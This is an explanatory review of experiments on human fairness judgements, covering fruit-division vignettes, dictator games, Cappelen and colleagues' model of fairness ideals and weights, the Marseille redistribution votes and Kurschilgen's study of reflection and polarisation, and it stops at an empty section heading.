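# How stated fairness judgements shift with reflection, prompting and the way people are asked

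## What a fairness judgement is and how experiments record it

A fairness judgement is a judgement about who should get how much of something. People make such judgements about wages, taxes and inheritances, and economists and psychologists have collected them in experiments since at least the early 1980s. Some researchers describe a division problem and ask for an answer, while others give people real money and observe what they do with it. Answers differ a good deal between people, and one person's answer can also change depending on whether she has stopped to think, what someone has drawn her attention to, whether she stands to gain, and how the researcher collects the answer.

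Suppose two people, Jones and Smith, are to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Jones likes grapefruit very much and would pay up to a dollar a pound for it, but detests avocados. Smith likes both equally and would pay up to fifty cents a pound for either. They are in the same tax bracket, and they cannot trade afterwards. What is the just division?

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, put this problem to 122 people and offered them five divisions to choose from. Nine in ten gave Smith all the avocados. They disagreed about the grapefruit, and it is hard to call any of the three most common answers a mistake. Of all respondents, 35% gave Jones all 12, so that neither person got fruit that the other valued more. Another 28% gave Jones 8 and Smith 4, which made the two shares equal in value, judged by what each person would pay for their own. And 24% gave Jones 9 and Smith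 3, the division that two bargainers would reach if each started out owning half of everything.

A person's *fairness ideal* is the division she considers fair in a given situation, or the rule that leads her to it. Her *fairness weight* is how much of her own gain she will give up to come closer to that ideal. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents had no fruit of their own at stake, so their answers reflect only their ideals. When people divide money they could keep, both the ideal and the weight shape their answers, and separating the two takes some work.

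### From invented cases to real money

A short invented case like the one about Jones and Smith is a *vignette*. Researchers like vignettes because they can change one fact and keep everything else the same. In another version, Yaari and Bar-Hillel replaced tastes with needs. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, Smith's extracts 50 from each grapefruit or avocado, and both care only about the vitamin. The arithmetic is the same as before, but 82% of 163 respondents now chose 8 grapefruit for Jones and 4 for Smith, which gives both the same amount of vitamin.

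They then reduced the vitamin Smith could get from each fruit to 20 milligrams. In a new group, 82% still equalised the vitamins, though this now meant giving Smith 8 grapefruit and Jones only 4. When Smith got just 9.1 milligrams per fruit, equalising left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and support for it fell to 38%. So most people seem to have divided the fruit by need until they thought this left Jones with too little.

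These shifts are consistent because a fairness ideal is a rule, and a sensible rule may treat needs and tastes differently. The puzzling cases are those in which people's answers change even though the facts stay the same.

A weakness of vignettes is that respondents have no money at stake. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues object that respondents never have to show that they are willing to act on the ideal they profess, so framing can sway the results.

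The simplest experiment with real money is the *dictator game*. One person, the dictator, receives a sum such as $10 and decides alone how much of it to pass to someone else, usually a stranger. Most dictators give something away, though a purely selfish one would keep everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* cites two meta-analyses, from 2011 and 2022, in which dictators gave away 28.35% and 29.65% of the money on average.

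A gift of 28% reveals little about what people consider fair. Nobody earned the money (economists call it "manna from heaven"), so researchers usually assume that everyone regards half as fair and attribute the shortfall to self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a philosopher might contest this assumption and that some cultures may accept it more readily than others. Even if the assumption holds, it fixes the ideal in advance, so the gift can measure only how much weight people give that ideal against self-interest.

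To let ideals differ, researchers add a *production phase*, in which participants first earn the money by working or investing. An equal split is then no longer the obvious answer, because one person may have put in more or had better luck.

Researchers also vary who decides. A dictator who keeps part of what she divides is a *stakeholder*. A *spectator* divides money between two other people and gains nothing from the decision. The term comes from Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", whom Konow (2003) invokes in the epigraph to *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*. Konow had used the design a few years earlier with undergraduates in Los Angeles, who knew how much each of two workers had produced and generally paid them in proportion (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022, *Attitudes to inequality*). Unlike a response to a vignette, a spectator's choice has real consequences for the workers.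 But it costs her nothing, so it is evidence about her fairness ideal and hardly any about how much weight she gives that ideal against her own gain.

Another way to get an impartial answer from people with a stake in the outcome is to put them behind a *veil of ignorance*, a device that experimenters took from the philosopher John Rawls. People choose a division before they know which place in it will be theirs. Aguiar (2013) compared stakeholders behind such a veil with two sorts of third party. Choices made behind the veil depend on people's attitudes to risk as well as on what they think is fair. In the fruit problem, someone with an even chance of being Jones or Smith will give Jones all the grapefruit if she only wants the highest expected value. If she dislikes risk, she may well prefer 8 and 4, where she does equally well as either.

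### Three rules for dividing what two people have produced

In the production phase of Cappelen and colleagues' experiment, each participant chooses how much to invest, and the money then grows at a rate the participant did not choose. For example, person 1 invests 200 at a return of 4 and produces 800, while person 2 invests 100 at a return of 2 and produces 200. Together they have produced 1,000, and the question is how much of it person 1 should get.

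A *strict egalitarian* answers 500. On this view, people should share the total X equally even if they contributed unequally, so the fair share is always X/2.

A *liberal egalitarian* holds people responsible only for their choices. On this view, the split should reflect person 1's choice to invest twice as much as person 2, but not the better return, which was luck. A liberal egalitarian therefore divides the total in proportion to the investments, which gives person 1 q₁/(q₁ + q₂) × X, or 667.

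A *libertarian* lets each person keep what their own investment produced, including any gain from good luck. Person 1's share is the return times the investment, a₁q₁, which is 800.

These are simplified versions of positions in political philosophy. Cappelen and colleagues cite Robert Nozick for the libertarian rule and John Roemer for the liberal egalitarian one. In later experiments, the same group mostly uses a work task instead of the investment, and refers to a "meritocratic" view instead of the liberal egalitarian one in the 2007 paper. The two views are much the same, since both hold that differences in performance, but not in luck, may justify unequal pay.

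### Separating the ideal from the weight

Now suppose person 1 is a stakeholder who decides the split herself, and she takes 800 and leaves 200. She may be a libertarian taking exactly what she believes is hers, or an egalitarian who believes 500 would be fair but takes 300 more.

The model of Cappelen and colleagues states the problem precisely. A person who takes an amount y for herself gets utility

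V = γy − β(y − m)²/(2X)

where m is the share she holds to be fair, γ is the importance she attaches to money and β the importance she attaches to fairness. The first term grows steadily with what she takes. The second is a penalty for departing from her ideal, and because of the square it starts out tiny and grows quickly. She goes on taking until one more krone is worth exactly as much to her as the extra unfairness costs her, that is, until γ = β(y − m)/X. Rearranged, this gives

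y = m + γX/β

So she takes her fair share plus a fixed fraction, γ/β, of the total. The ratio β/γ is her fairness weight, and the higher it is, the closer she stays to m. If it is so low that the formula gives more than the total, she keeps everything. Someone who believes in equal shares keeps everything whenever β/γ is 2 or less.

Under these formulas, a libertarian who cares only about fairness would take 800, because her m is 800 and the penalty keeps her from taking more. A strict egalitarian would take 800 if 500 + 1,000 × γ/β = 800, which makes β/γ about 3.3. A liberal egalitarian would take 800 if her β/γ were 7.5. One observed choice of 800 is therefore compatible with all three ideals, and no statistical method can identify which one a person holds from that choice alone.

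Another choice by the same person can. For example, she could switch roles and be the one who invested 100 at a return of 2, with her ideal and weight unchanged.

| Ideal | Fair share as the larger investor | β/γ at which she takes 800 | Fair share with roles reversed | What she takes with roles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 500 | 3.3 | 500 | 800 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 667 | 7.5 | 333 | 467 |
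| Libertarian | 800 | no limit (only fairness counts) | 200 | 200 |

The three people who looked alike now take 800, 467 and 200. The libertarian takes less when she has contributed less, while the strict egalitarian takes 800 whatever she contributed.

The distinction matters for any study of changing answers. Suppose someone takes 800 on Monday and, after an hour's reflection on justice, 650 on Tuesday. She may have changed her view of what is fair, or she may hold the same view and care about it more. The amount alone doesn't show which, and the same research group later ran an experiment on reflection to find out.

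The comparison in the table depends on her keeping the same ideal in both roles, which people might not do. Someone could be a libertarian when she has produced a lot and an egalitarian when she has not, taking 800 in the first case and 500 in the second. In the model, this opportunist is almost indistinguishable from a sincere liberal egalitarian. A liberal egalitarian with a β/γ of about 6.7 would take 817 and 483, which round to 800 and 500 to the nearest hundred.

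Cappelen and colleagues tested whether students engaged in "moral wriggling", meaning that they picked whichever fairness rule was most convenient. In some of their cases all three rules prescribe an equal split, so a student gains nothing by choosing between them. In the rest, a student who always picked the most convenient rule could have justified taking 59.3% on average instead of 50%. Students took 71% where there was no room for wriggling and 73% where there was, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.28). This is decent evidence against wholesale opportunism but weaker evidence against a little of it, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that some individuals may have wriggled.

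### The 2007 experiment

The participants were 96 first-year students at the Norwegian School of Economics and Business Administration. Each received a credit of 300 Norwegian kroner, about 50 dollars at the time, and a randomly assigned rate of return that would either double or quadruple whatever they invested. They could invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two games, up to 300 in total, and kept whatever they did not invest.

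In each game, both students then saw their partner's return, investment and earnings, and each proposed a division of the joint total. A random draw selected one game, and one of the two proposals in it, for payment. An accounting office paid the students under code numbers, so the researchers could not tell how much each student had earned, which removes at least one reason to feign generosity. A software fault spoiled one pair's entries, leaving 190 usable situations.

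As Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2005) explain in an earlier working paper, each student met one partner with the same return as her own and one with a different return. This gave the researchers a useful spread of cases:

- In 44 situations the partners had the same return and the same investment. All three rules then prescribe half each.
- In 50 situations only the investments differed. Liberal egalitarians and libertarians agree here, against strict egalitarians.
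- In 54 situations only the returns differed, and only a libertarian would depart from equality.
- In 42 situations both differed. The rules then mostly give three different answers, but not always. An investment of 100 at a return of 4 and one of 200 at a return of 2 both produce 400, so strict egalitarians and libertarians would both split the money evenly, and only a liberal egalitarian would object.

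Students offered their partners 27.1% of the total on average, close to the figure for ordinary dictator games. Of all offers, 31% were zero and 27% were exactly half.

The average offer carries no information about which fairness ideal people hold. Each rule divides the whole sum between the two partners, so if both follow the same rule, their offers average half the total. In the example above, two libertarians would offer 200 and 800, and two strict egalitarians would each offer 500. The way offers vary with investments and returns can distinguish the ideals, and Cappelen and colleagues fitted their model to this pattern, adding a random element because real choices are noisy.

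They estimate that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. Leaving out any of the three ideals made the model fit the data clearly worse. But with only 96 students, the estimated shares are imprecise. The standard error on the strict egalitarian share is 9 percentage points, so anything from about 26% to 61% is compatible with the data, and the order of the two largest groups is uncertain.

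The estimated share of strict egalitarians is well above the 27% of offers that were exactly half. Cappelen and colleagues attribute this mainly to students who believed in equal shares but took more anyway. The estimated weights fit that explanation. At the median β/γ of about 7.7, a student takes her fair share plus 13% of the total, so if she thinks half of 1,000 kroner is fair, she keeps around 630. About 35% of the students cared so little about fairness that the model predicts they would take everything, another 35% acted mostly in line with their ideal, and the remaining 30% fell in between.

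The design gives readers reason to be a little cautious about the liberal egalitarian share. Of the 96 students, 85 invested their full 300 kroner. About half of these put 200 in the first game and 100 in the second, and the rest did the reverse. So when one student had invested more than her partner in a given game, it was mostly because the partner had put the larger sum in the other game, which is a rather weak reason to say that she deserved more. A liberal egalitarian who guessed this might have ignored the difference and split equally, and would then have looked like a strict egalitarian.

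### Shares of a population

We cannot tell from the experiment which students were the libertarians. In the model nobody gives away more than she thinks fair, so a generous offer can rule out an ideal. But 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three ideals required, which rules out none of them. The table above suggests that two exact choices might identify a person's ideal, but almost all the real offers were in round hundreds and there was some noise in them. A student who kept everything both times could have held any ideal.

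The estimation avoids this problem by not assigning any student an ideal. It calculates how probable each student's choices would be if she were a strict egalitarian, averaging over all the fairness weights she might have, and repeats this for the other two ideals. It then combines the three probabilities in proportion to the assumed share of each ideal in the population. The published shares are those that make all the students' choices together most probable. Similarly, someone could estimate what fraction of the dice in a bag are loaded by throwing each die twice, without being able to tell whether a particular die is loaded.

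The method assumes, without support from the choices, that everyone holds one of the three ideals and that the fairness weights have the same distribution whichever ideal people hold. If libertarians were greedier than egalitarians, for example, the estimated shares would be wrong. Cappelen and colleagues tried several other specifications, including different penalty terms and more general distributions of weights, and the shares changed by only a few percentage points. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) remain wary of the approach. They write in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* that when people have a stake, separating self-interest from fairness takes strong assumptions about the form of the utility function, so they prefer to use spectators.

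In the usual spectator experiment, two workers do a task, one provisionally gets $6 and the other nothing, and a spectator may redistribute the money. Some spectators are told that a lottery picked the winner, and others that the more productive worker won. Almås and colleagues explain how to infer fairness ideals from these choices without a utility function. Spectators who equalise even when the more productive worker won are egalitarians, and those who keep the inequality even when it came from a lottery are libertarians. The share of meritocrats is the proportion of spectators who accept inequality based on performance minus the proportion who accept it when it is based on luck. By this method, the United States and Norway have about the same share of meritocrats. The main difference is that the United States has more libertarians and Norway has more egalitarians. *Fairness Across the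 World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries.

The spectator design is much cleaner, but it still yields only shares of a population. In its standard form, each spectator decides about a single pair of workers, so the meritocratic share is calculated as a difference between two separate groups of spectators, and no individual can be identified as a meritocrat.

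Preuss and colleagues had each of 271 MBA students at Cornell University make three such decisions, which allows a closer look at individuals. By the standard calculation, 9.9% counted as egalitarians, 22.6% as meritocrats and 23.2% as libertarians. The other 44.3% fitted none of the three ideals. Many in this last group redistributed more after a lottery than after a contest of performance, as a meritocrat would, but still let the lucky winner keep a premium. The 2007 model has no category for such students, and would have had to fit their choices with one of its three ideals, a fairness weight and noise.

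## Does reflecting on fairness change the weight or the ideal?

The person in the earlier example keeps 800 out of 1,000 before reflecting on justice and 650 afterwards. Either the weight she gives fairness or her ideal of it may have changed. She may be a strict egalitarian who now cares twice as much about fairness. In the model from the last section, raising her β/γ from 3.3 to 6.7 lowers the amount she keeps from 800 to 650. Or she may have been a liberal egalitarian with a β/γ of 7.5 who has become a strict one. She would then keep 633, which is close to 650.

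The two cases lead to different outcomes when she is the smaller investor. If she has come to care more about fairness, she again keeps 650 instead of 800, but if she has changed her ideal, she keeps 633 instead of 467, which leaves her partner worse off than if she had never reflected. In the model, a higher fairness weight can only help the other person, whereas a new ideal can help or harm them, depending on how much each person contributed.

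Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) looked for both kinds of change in *The importance of moral reflection and self-reported data in a dictator game*. They used *structured reflection*, in which people answer set questions about what is fair before they make the decision under study. Participants first said what division they would consider fair in several hypothetical situations. They then faced the same situations in a dictator game with a production phase and real money.

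Cappelen and colleagues report that reflection had a "moderate" effect on the weight people gave to fairness and a "strong" effect on what they considered fair. We might expect the reverse if people already knew what was fair and only needed reminding of it.

The result complicates the use of reflection as a research tool. If reflection only raised the weight people give fairness, a researcher could use it to remove some of the influence of self-interest and see their ideals more clearly. But if reflection also changes the ideals, the researcher learns what people think after reflecting, which may differ from what they thought before. A higher weight also doesn't necessarily make people agree. Kurschilgen found that stating moral opinions behind a veil of ignorance made people's choices more polarised.

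### A vote in a council chamber

*How We Earn Money Matters*, by Bono, Chanel and colleagues, describes an experiment in which about 200 members of the public first earned money and then voted on whether to redistribute it. It took place in November 2008 in the council chamber of the regional government in Marseille, where every seat has a screen and voting buttons. Participants had signed up for a study called "To succeed in Marseilles", which offered up to 40 euros for an hour and a half.

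There were four ways to earn money, and in each the difference between success and failure was 10 euros:

- **Effort.** Participants copied symbols for five minutes, and those who scored above the median received 10 euros.
- **Circumstances.** Natives of Marseille received 10 euros. Everyone had given their place of birth on a form beforehand, without knowing that it would matter.
- **Brute luck.** Each seat had an envelope with a coloured slip inside, and people whose slip matched a ball drawn from a bag received 10 euros.
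- **Option luck.** Participants could stake 4 euros on whether a random number would be odd or even like their seat number. Winners received 10 euros.

The last two terms come from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Brute luck happens to people whatever they do, while option luck is the outcome of a gamble they could have declined. Dworkin held that society should compensate people for bad brute luck but not for bad option luck.

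For each source of income in turn, the participants then voted on whether each winner should give up 2.50 euros to the losers. A simple majority decided each vote, and nobody learned any result until all four votes were over.

On the first day, 95 people began with structured reflection. An experimenter read out vignettes about two salesmen whose bonuses depended on how many customers they visited, how well connected their parents were, which sales territory they happened to get, and whether they took the risk of selling a new product. Participants rated each kind of bonus on a scale from very unfair to very fair. The 107 people who came on the second day heard no vignettes but otherwise followed the same procedure.

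| Source of income | Called the bonus unfair | Voted to redistribute, no vignettes | Voted to redistribute, after vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| Effort | 7% | 41% | 35% |
| Brute luck | 64% | 57% | 58% |
| Option luck | 9% | 31% | 27% |

In both sessions, majorities voted to redistribute gains from circumstances and brute luck, and to leave gains from effort and option luck alone. Whether people stood to gain also affected their votes. In the session without vignettes, 78% of those with the losing colour of slip voted to redistribute, compared with 35% of those with the winning colour.

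With the vignettes, support for redistribution fell for three of the four sources and barely changed for the fourth. Bono and colleagues had expected prior reflection to make people less self-interested, following political theorists who count private thought ("deliberation within") as a form of public deliberation. After they controlled for differences between the two groups in wages, age, religion and other characteristics, reflection had no significant overall effect on any of the votes.

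The largest raw change is the drop of 10 percentage points for circumstances, for which Bono and colleagues report a p-value of 0.052. That value matches a one-sided test, which is hard to justify when nobody predicted a change in that direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.10.

The experiment also had only around 100 people in each session, so a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two of these percentages extends about 13 points either way. The data for brute luck, for example, are compatible with anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 14. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect of reflection, but it could easily have missed an effect of five or ten points.

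### Weight and ideal in the Marseille votes

A vote for redistribution, like a division of money, may come from an ideal or from self-interest. In *Option Luck versus Brute Luck*, Bono, Chanel and colleagues separate the two with a simple model. They assume that, for a given source of income, a share q of people think winners should compensate losers, and the rest think everyone should keep what they got. They also assume that a share p of people vote for their own interest whenever it conflicts with their view.

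A winner then votes for redistribution only if she believes in compensation and does not put her own interest first. A loser votes against it only if she believes that people should keep what they got and, again, does not put her own interest first. Therefore

share of winners voting yes = q(1 − p)

share of losers voting no = (1 − q)(1 − p)

The two shares add up to 1 − p, which gives p and then q. In the session without vignettes, 66.7% of those born in Marseille voted to share the gains from their birthplace, and 19.7% of the others voted against receiving any. These add up to 86.4%, so p is 13.6% and q is 66.7/86.4, or 77%.

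Here q describes people's ideals. The share p is a rough inverse of the fairness weight, since it counts the people whose weight is too low to override their interest. Their estimates for the two sessions are:

| Source of income | Favour compensation (q): no vignettes | After vignettes | Put own interest first (p): no vignettes | After vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 77% | 68% | 14% | 36% |
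| Effort | 40% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Brute luck | 61% | 63% | 44% | 34% |
| Option luck | 24% | 19% | 34% | 34% |

None of the four changes in the ideal is statistically significant. Averaged over the four sources, the share who put their own interest first is 27% without vignettes and 31% with them. Of the eight comparisons, only the rise from 14% to 36% for circumstances is significant at the 10% level, and it is not significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one such result in eight comparisons.

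The apparent effect of reflection also looks like a peculiarity of the comparison group. The team ran two more sessions without the vignettes. In one, 110 people copied Chinese characters instead of simple symbols, so that the task would reward talent as well as effort. In the other, 120 people were invited to sign a petition before they entered the room. The rule about birthplace stayed the same. The share of Marseille natives who voted to give up some of their gain was 42% in the talent session, 45% in the petition session and 43% after the vignettes, compared with 67% in the comparison session, which had 36 natives. If eight of those 36 had voted differently, the effect would have vanished.

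This illustrates a general weakness of the design. Each treatment had a single session, on its own day. The researchers randomized the order of the reflection and comparison sessions, but that was a single random choice, so any other difference between the sessions will look like an effect of the treatment. Statistical controls can correct for a difference in wages, but not for something that happened during a session.

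One weakness of the model is its assumption that winners and losers start with the same ideals. This is reasonable for brute luck, because the researchers distributed the coloured slips without regard to who would sit where. It is much less reasonable for effort, because people who think hard work deserves a reward may also have copied symbols more diligently. They would then vote to keep their winnings on principle, and the model would count some of that as self-interest.

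### The petition in the 2025 paper

The Marseille data seem to have been published in a journal only much later. *Preferences for redistributive justice* (Chanel, Luchini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a "petition for equality of opportunity" made participants vote more in favour of redistribution. The paper almost certainly draws on the 2008 sessions, because four of the six original researchers wrote it and the four sources of income, the sequence of majority votes and the petition all match.

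This does not reverse the null result, because the petition was a separate treatment with different people. It may look like a reversal, especially because Bono and colleagues call their vignettes the "equality of opportunity questionnaire". Before participants in the petition treatment entered the chamber, psychology students asked them to support anonymous CVs for internship applications, which they could refuse to do. Signing a petition means taking a side on a public question, which is rather different from rating the bonuses of two fictional salesmen. The abstract of the 2025 paper contains no claim about reflection.

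The effect of the petition is hard to see in the raw votes. Across the four sources of income, 51.5% of votes in the petition session were for redistribution, compared with 51.2% in the comparison session. Support in the petition session was higher for effort and option luck, and lower for circumstances and brute luck. If these are the same data, the reported effect must depend on adjustments for who took part and who had won, or on particular sources. The petition, like the vignettes, had only one session.

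Chanel and colleagues also report that people voted for more redistribution when they knew how earnings were distributed. The design behind this result is stronger, because it compares people within the same session, a random half of whom received a chart of everyone's total earnings. The direction of the effect is less certain, because in the earlier analysis of the reflection and comparison sessions, people with the chart were more likely to vote for redistributing gains from effort but, if anything, less likely to vote for redistributing gains from circumstances.

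### Why the two experiments may disagree

The Norwegian experiment found that reflection changed both the weight and the ideal, but the Marseille experiment found no change in either. Bono and colleagues note this conflict, but differences between the two designs could explain it.

In the Norwegian experiment, people reflected on the same situations they would later face. Suppose a participant has no firm view and writes "half each" because it is the easiest answer to defend. When the same case comes up with real money, she may give close to half to avoid contradicting herself. A model fitted to choices like hers would estimate more egalitarians and a higher fairness weight, though she has hardly thought about justice. Bono and colleagues used vignettes about salesmen partly to keep participants from anchoring on their earlier answers. A participant who has called a salesman's inherited connections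 unfair can still vote to keep the 10 euros she got for being born in Marseille without feeling inconsistent.

The lack of an effect in Marseille therefore fits the suspicion that anchoring caused much of the effect in Norway. It equally fits the explanation that people reflected on salesmen and reached sincere conclusions, but saw no connection to birthplaces and ping-pong balls.

The null result in Marseille is even less surprising because the comparison group also did some structured reflection. After the earning stage and just before the votes, both groups answered four hypothetical questions about whether it would be fair to redistribute part of the winners' gains from each source. These were the same cases they were about to vote on, so the experiment compared two rounds of reflection with one. If stating a view about the case at hand changes people's judgements, as the Norwegian result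 suggests, it would have done so in both groups, and a comparison between them could not reveal the effect.

Dividing money also differs from voting. A dictator decides the outcome alone and loses every krone she gives away, whereas a voter among 95 decides the outcome only if the others are tied. Even if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a tie is about 8%, so voting against her own interest costs a winner roughly 20 cents on average. With stakes that low, a vote is a poor measure of how much people will give up for fairness.

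Votes are also a coarse measure of ideals. Someone who thinks the lucky should hand over 2 euros and someone who thinks they should hand over 5 will probably both vote for a transfer of 2.50. If reflection moved a person from the first view to the second, her vote would stay the same, but in a dictator game she could give more.

On balance, the Marseille experiment does little to undermine the Norwegian one. The Norwegian result is evidence that people divide money differently after saying what would be fair in the same situation. The Marseille data show no sign that reflecting on one situation carries over to another, but that is a separate question.

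### Do people act on the ideals they state?

Both experiments recorded what people said was fair as well as what they did, so they can also show how well one predicts the other.

The Marseille participants' votes differed from their stated views, but by much less than the threefold gap between the reported figures. In the vignettes, 48.4% of participants called both circumstances and brute luck unfair, but only 16.8% voted to redistribute for both, and Bono and colleagues conclude that the votes diverge widely from the stated views. However, the 16.8% covers only people who voted to redistribute for those two sources and no others. Including people who also voted to redistribute for effort, option luck or everything raises the share to about 45%, and the share in the comparison session is also about 45%. The 48.4% likewise excludes anyone who also called effort or option luck unfair. The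 full share who found both circumstances and brute luck unfair must lie between 48% and 64%.

These totals could agree even if different people were behind them, so it is better to compare each person's answers. Only on brute luck were participants divided enough for a useful comparison. Of the 61 people who had called the salesman's lucky territory unfair, 41 (67%) voted to redistribute gains from the coloured slips. Of the 34 who had called it fair, 14 (41%) did. (The paper's cross-table has 20 instead of 14, but then the votes would not add up to the total of 55 reported elsewhere.) People's judgements about an imaginary salesman therefore partly predicted their votes on their own money, though a third of those who objected to luck in the story voted against redistributing the gains from it in real life.

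Bono and colleagues read the figures differently. One of their models is meant to separate the influence of the stated view from unobserved traits that may affect both the view and the vote. In that model, stated views do not significantly predict votes for any source. But with 95 people, the model is extremely imprecise. For circumstances, the estimated effect of the stated view is 0.95 with a standard error of nearly 3, so the model could hardly have detected a relationship of any plausible size.

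In another model, they find that people who had called brute luck unfair were more likely to vote for redistribution (p = 0.013), and they take this as the only sign that reflection had an effect. The result more likely shows that people's stated views help predict their votes. The comparison group never heard the vignettes, so nobody knows which of its members would have called brute luck unfair, or how those members voted. Since overall support for redistribution was almost identical in the two sessions, the simplest reading is that the vignettes revealed who already thought brute luck was unfair and changed few minds.

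From the Norwegian findings, Cappelen and colleagues conclude that self-reports have "substantial informational value", yet add no explanatory power to a model estimated on choices alone. These conclusions are compatible. If a researcher has only a participant's statement that equal shares are fair, it helps her predict how that participant will divide money. Once she has fitted a model to the actual divisions, the statement no longer improves the explanation.

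This is still a little surprising, because such a model often cannot identify which ideal a person holds, and a sincere statement ought to reveal it. The reason may partly be that knowing the ideal does not help explain the choices of people who keep nearly everything. People's statements may also only loosely match the ideals they act on, as the votes on brute luck in Marseille would suggest.

Self-reports are still worth using despite this finding, which comes from a setting where researchers had watched people divide money in the same situations they wanted to explain. Researchers who have only a survey lack such observations, and for them the relevant result is that the answers were informative.

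Cappelen and colleagues also used the self-reports to look for opportunists, people whose ideal depends on how much they have produced. Someone who says that equal shares are fair and then takes most of the money may be an opportunist, or may have given in to temptation. The researchers found little sign that people who departed from their reported ideal had switched to a more convenient one.

That agrees with their earlier test for moral wriggling. It is reassuring for treating ideal and weight separately, because a person whose ideal follows her interest has no stable ideal to measure. But a participant who has just written down what is fair in a situation can't adopt a more convenient principle without contradicting herself. People who have never had to commit themselves may find it easier to switch principles.

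## Does reflection bring people closer together or drive them apart?

Many philosophers have hoped that people who think carefully about fairness will come to agree about it. Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen (2023), in *Personal and societal conflict of distributive principles and preferences*, trace this hope through the social contract tradition from Hobbes and Locke to Rawls. In that tradition, institutions are legitimate if people would agree to them after deliberating rationally under impartial conditions. John Stuart Mill made the more practical argument that debate lets decision-makers notice and correct their mistakes.

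Reflection could just as plausibly drive people apart. Two people who have never thought much about fairness may behave alike because both want the money. If reflection leads them to act on conflicting principles, they will start to behave differently.

### Why reflection might increase disagreement

Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, turns this second possibility into a model. A person has three targets: the action that earns her the most, the action her group usually takes, and the action she thinks is right. She loses utility in proportion to the squared distance from each target, multiplied by a weight. Her best choice is then the weighted average of the three. For two people who differ only in what they think is right, it follows that

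gap between choices = moral weight / (income weight + norm weight + moral weight) × gap between ideals

Suppose the possible actions lie on a scale from 0 to 100. One person thinks 0 is right and the other thinks 100 is. Both would earn the most at 50, which is also what most people choose. With weights of 3 for income, 1 for the group norm and 1 for morality, they choose 40 and 60, a gap of 20. If reflection raises the moral weight to 4, they choose 25 and 75, so the gap grows to 50 even though neither has changed her mind about what is right.

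A stronger wish to conform would instead narrow the gap, from 50 to 33 if the norm weight then rose from 1 to 5. Kurschilgen therefore also tested whether telling people how their peers behave reduces polarisation. He points out that this could backfire, because seeing selfish peers may remind people how far common behaviour is from what they think is right.

The prediction depends on how a model represents self-interest. Here, wanting money moves people with opposite ideals towards the same point. In the model of Cappelen and colleagues, however, each person takes what she thinks is her fair share plus a fraction of the total that depends on her fairness weight (β/γ). The amounts taken by two people with the same weight therefore differ by exactly as much as their ideals do. If one thinks her fair share of 1,000 is 500 and the other thinks hers is 800, they take 700 and 1,000 when the weight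 is 5, and 600 and 900 when it is 10. The gap shrinks only when the weight is so low that one or both of them keep everything. We should therefore expect reflection to polarise behaviour mainly where self-interest had been making people act alike.

### An experiment with opposed ideals

Kurschilgen designed a dictator game in which the selfish choice lies between two moral extremes. The 640 participants, mostly undergraduates, took part at a laboratory in Bonn, and half of them were deciders. Each decider made 36 choices between a selfish option A and an option B that cost her 10 tokens (10 cents) and changed the recipient's income. She was richer than the recipient in half of the choices and poorer in the other half. Within each half, B raised the recipient's income in half of the choices and lowered it in the rest.

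People with different ideals choose differently when they are poorer than the recipient. In one task, the decider has 110 tokens and can give up 10 to raise the recipient from 120 to 204. In another, she has 90 and can give up 10 to lower the recipient from 180 to 96. Someone who wants the largest total makes the first sacrifice, and someone who wants equality makes the second. Someone who cares only about the poorest person makes neither, because the decider is already the poorer of the two. When the decider is richer, all three would give up tokens to raise the recipient's income.

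In the reflection groups, participants first went through all 36 tasks behind a veil of ignorance and stated which option they found morally right. Their answers were private and did not affect anyone's pay, but each decider saw her own answers again on the screen when she made the real choices.

Kurschilgen measured how many tokens deciders gave up in total and how polarised they were. Polarisation here is the standard deviation of deciders' choices when they were poorer, counting tokens spent to raise the recipient's income as positive and tokens spent to lower it as negative.

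| | Tokens given up: no reflection | After reflection | Polarisation: no reflection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about peers | 37 | 71 | 33 | 44 |
| Information about peers | 32 | 60 | 28 | 37 |

Reflection nearly doubled the sacrifice and raised polarisation by about a third, whether or not people had information about their peers. All four differences are statistically significant.

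The increase in polarisation largely coincided with a growing difference between men and women. After reflection, men's choices were 46 tokens closer to the largest total but hardly any closer to equality. Women's choices were 25 tokens closer to equality, and their move towards the largest total was too small to distinguish from chance.

Reflection polarised people where their ideals differed, but it also moved them in a common direction where their ideals agreed. After statistical controls, people gave up about 31 more tokens following reflection. Using the distances to each ideal that Kurschilgen reports, we estimate that around 20 of these went towards raising the income of a poorer recipient. All three ideals favour this because it both increases the total and reduces inequality.

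The information about peers showed what share of earlier deciders had chosen each option, and the majority had chosen the selfish one in every task. Kurschilgen found that this information had no significant effect on sacrifice or polarisation, but the study could have missed one. Among people who had reflected, polarisation was lower with the information (37) than without it (44), as conformity predicts, and the groups were too small to distinguish a difference of that size from chance (p = 0.24).

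He also notes that the response may depend on what people expected. Someone who thought others were generous may become more selfish on learning the truth, while someone who expected worse may become more generous, and these changes would cancel out. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports shifts in both directions in an experiment with 2,159 people who judged moral dilemmas. When participants learned how divided other people were, 15.9% of their judgements weakened, compared with 5.3% in the control group, but more judgements also became stronger.

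### Did reflection change only the weight?

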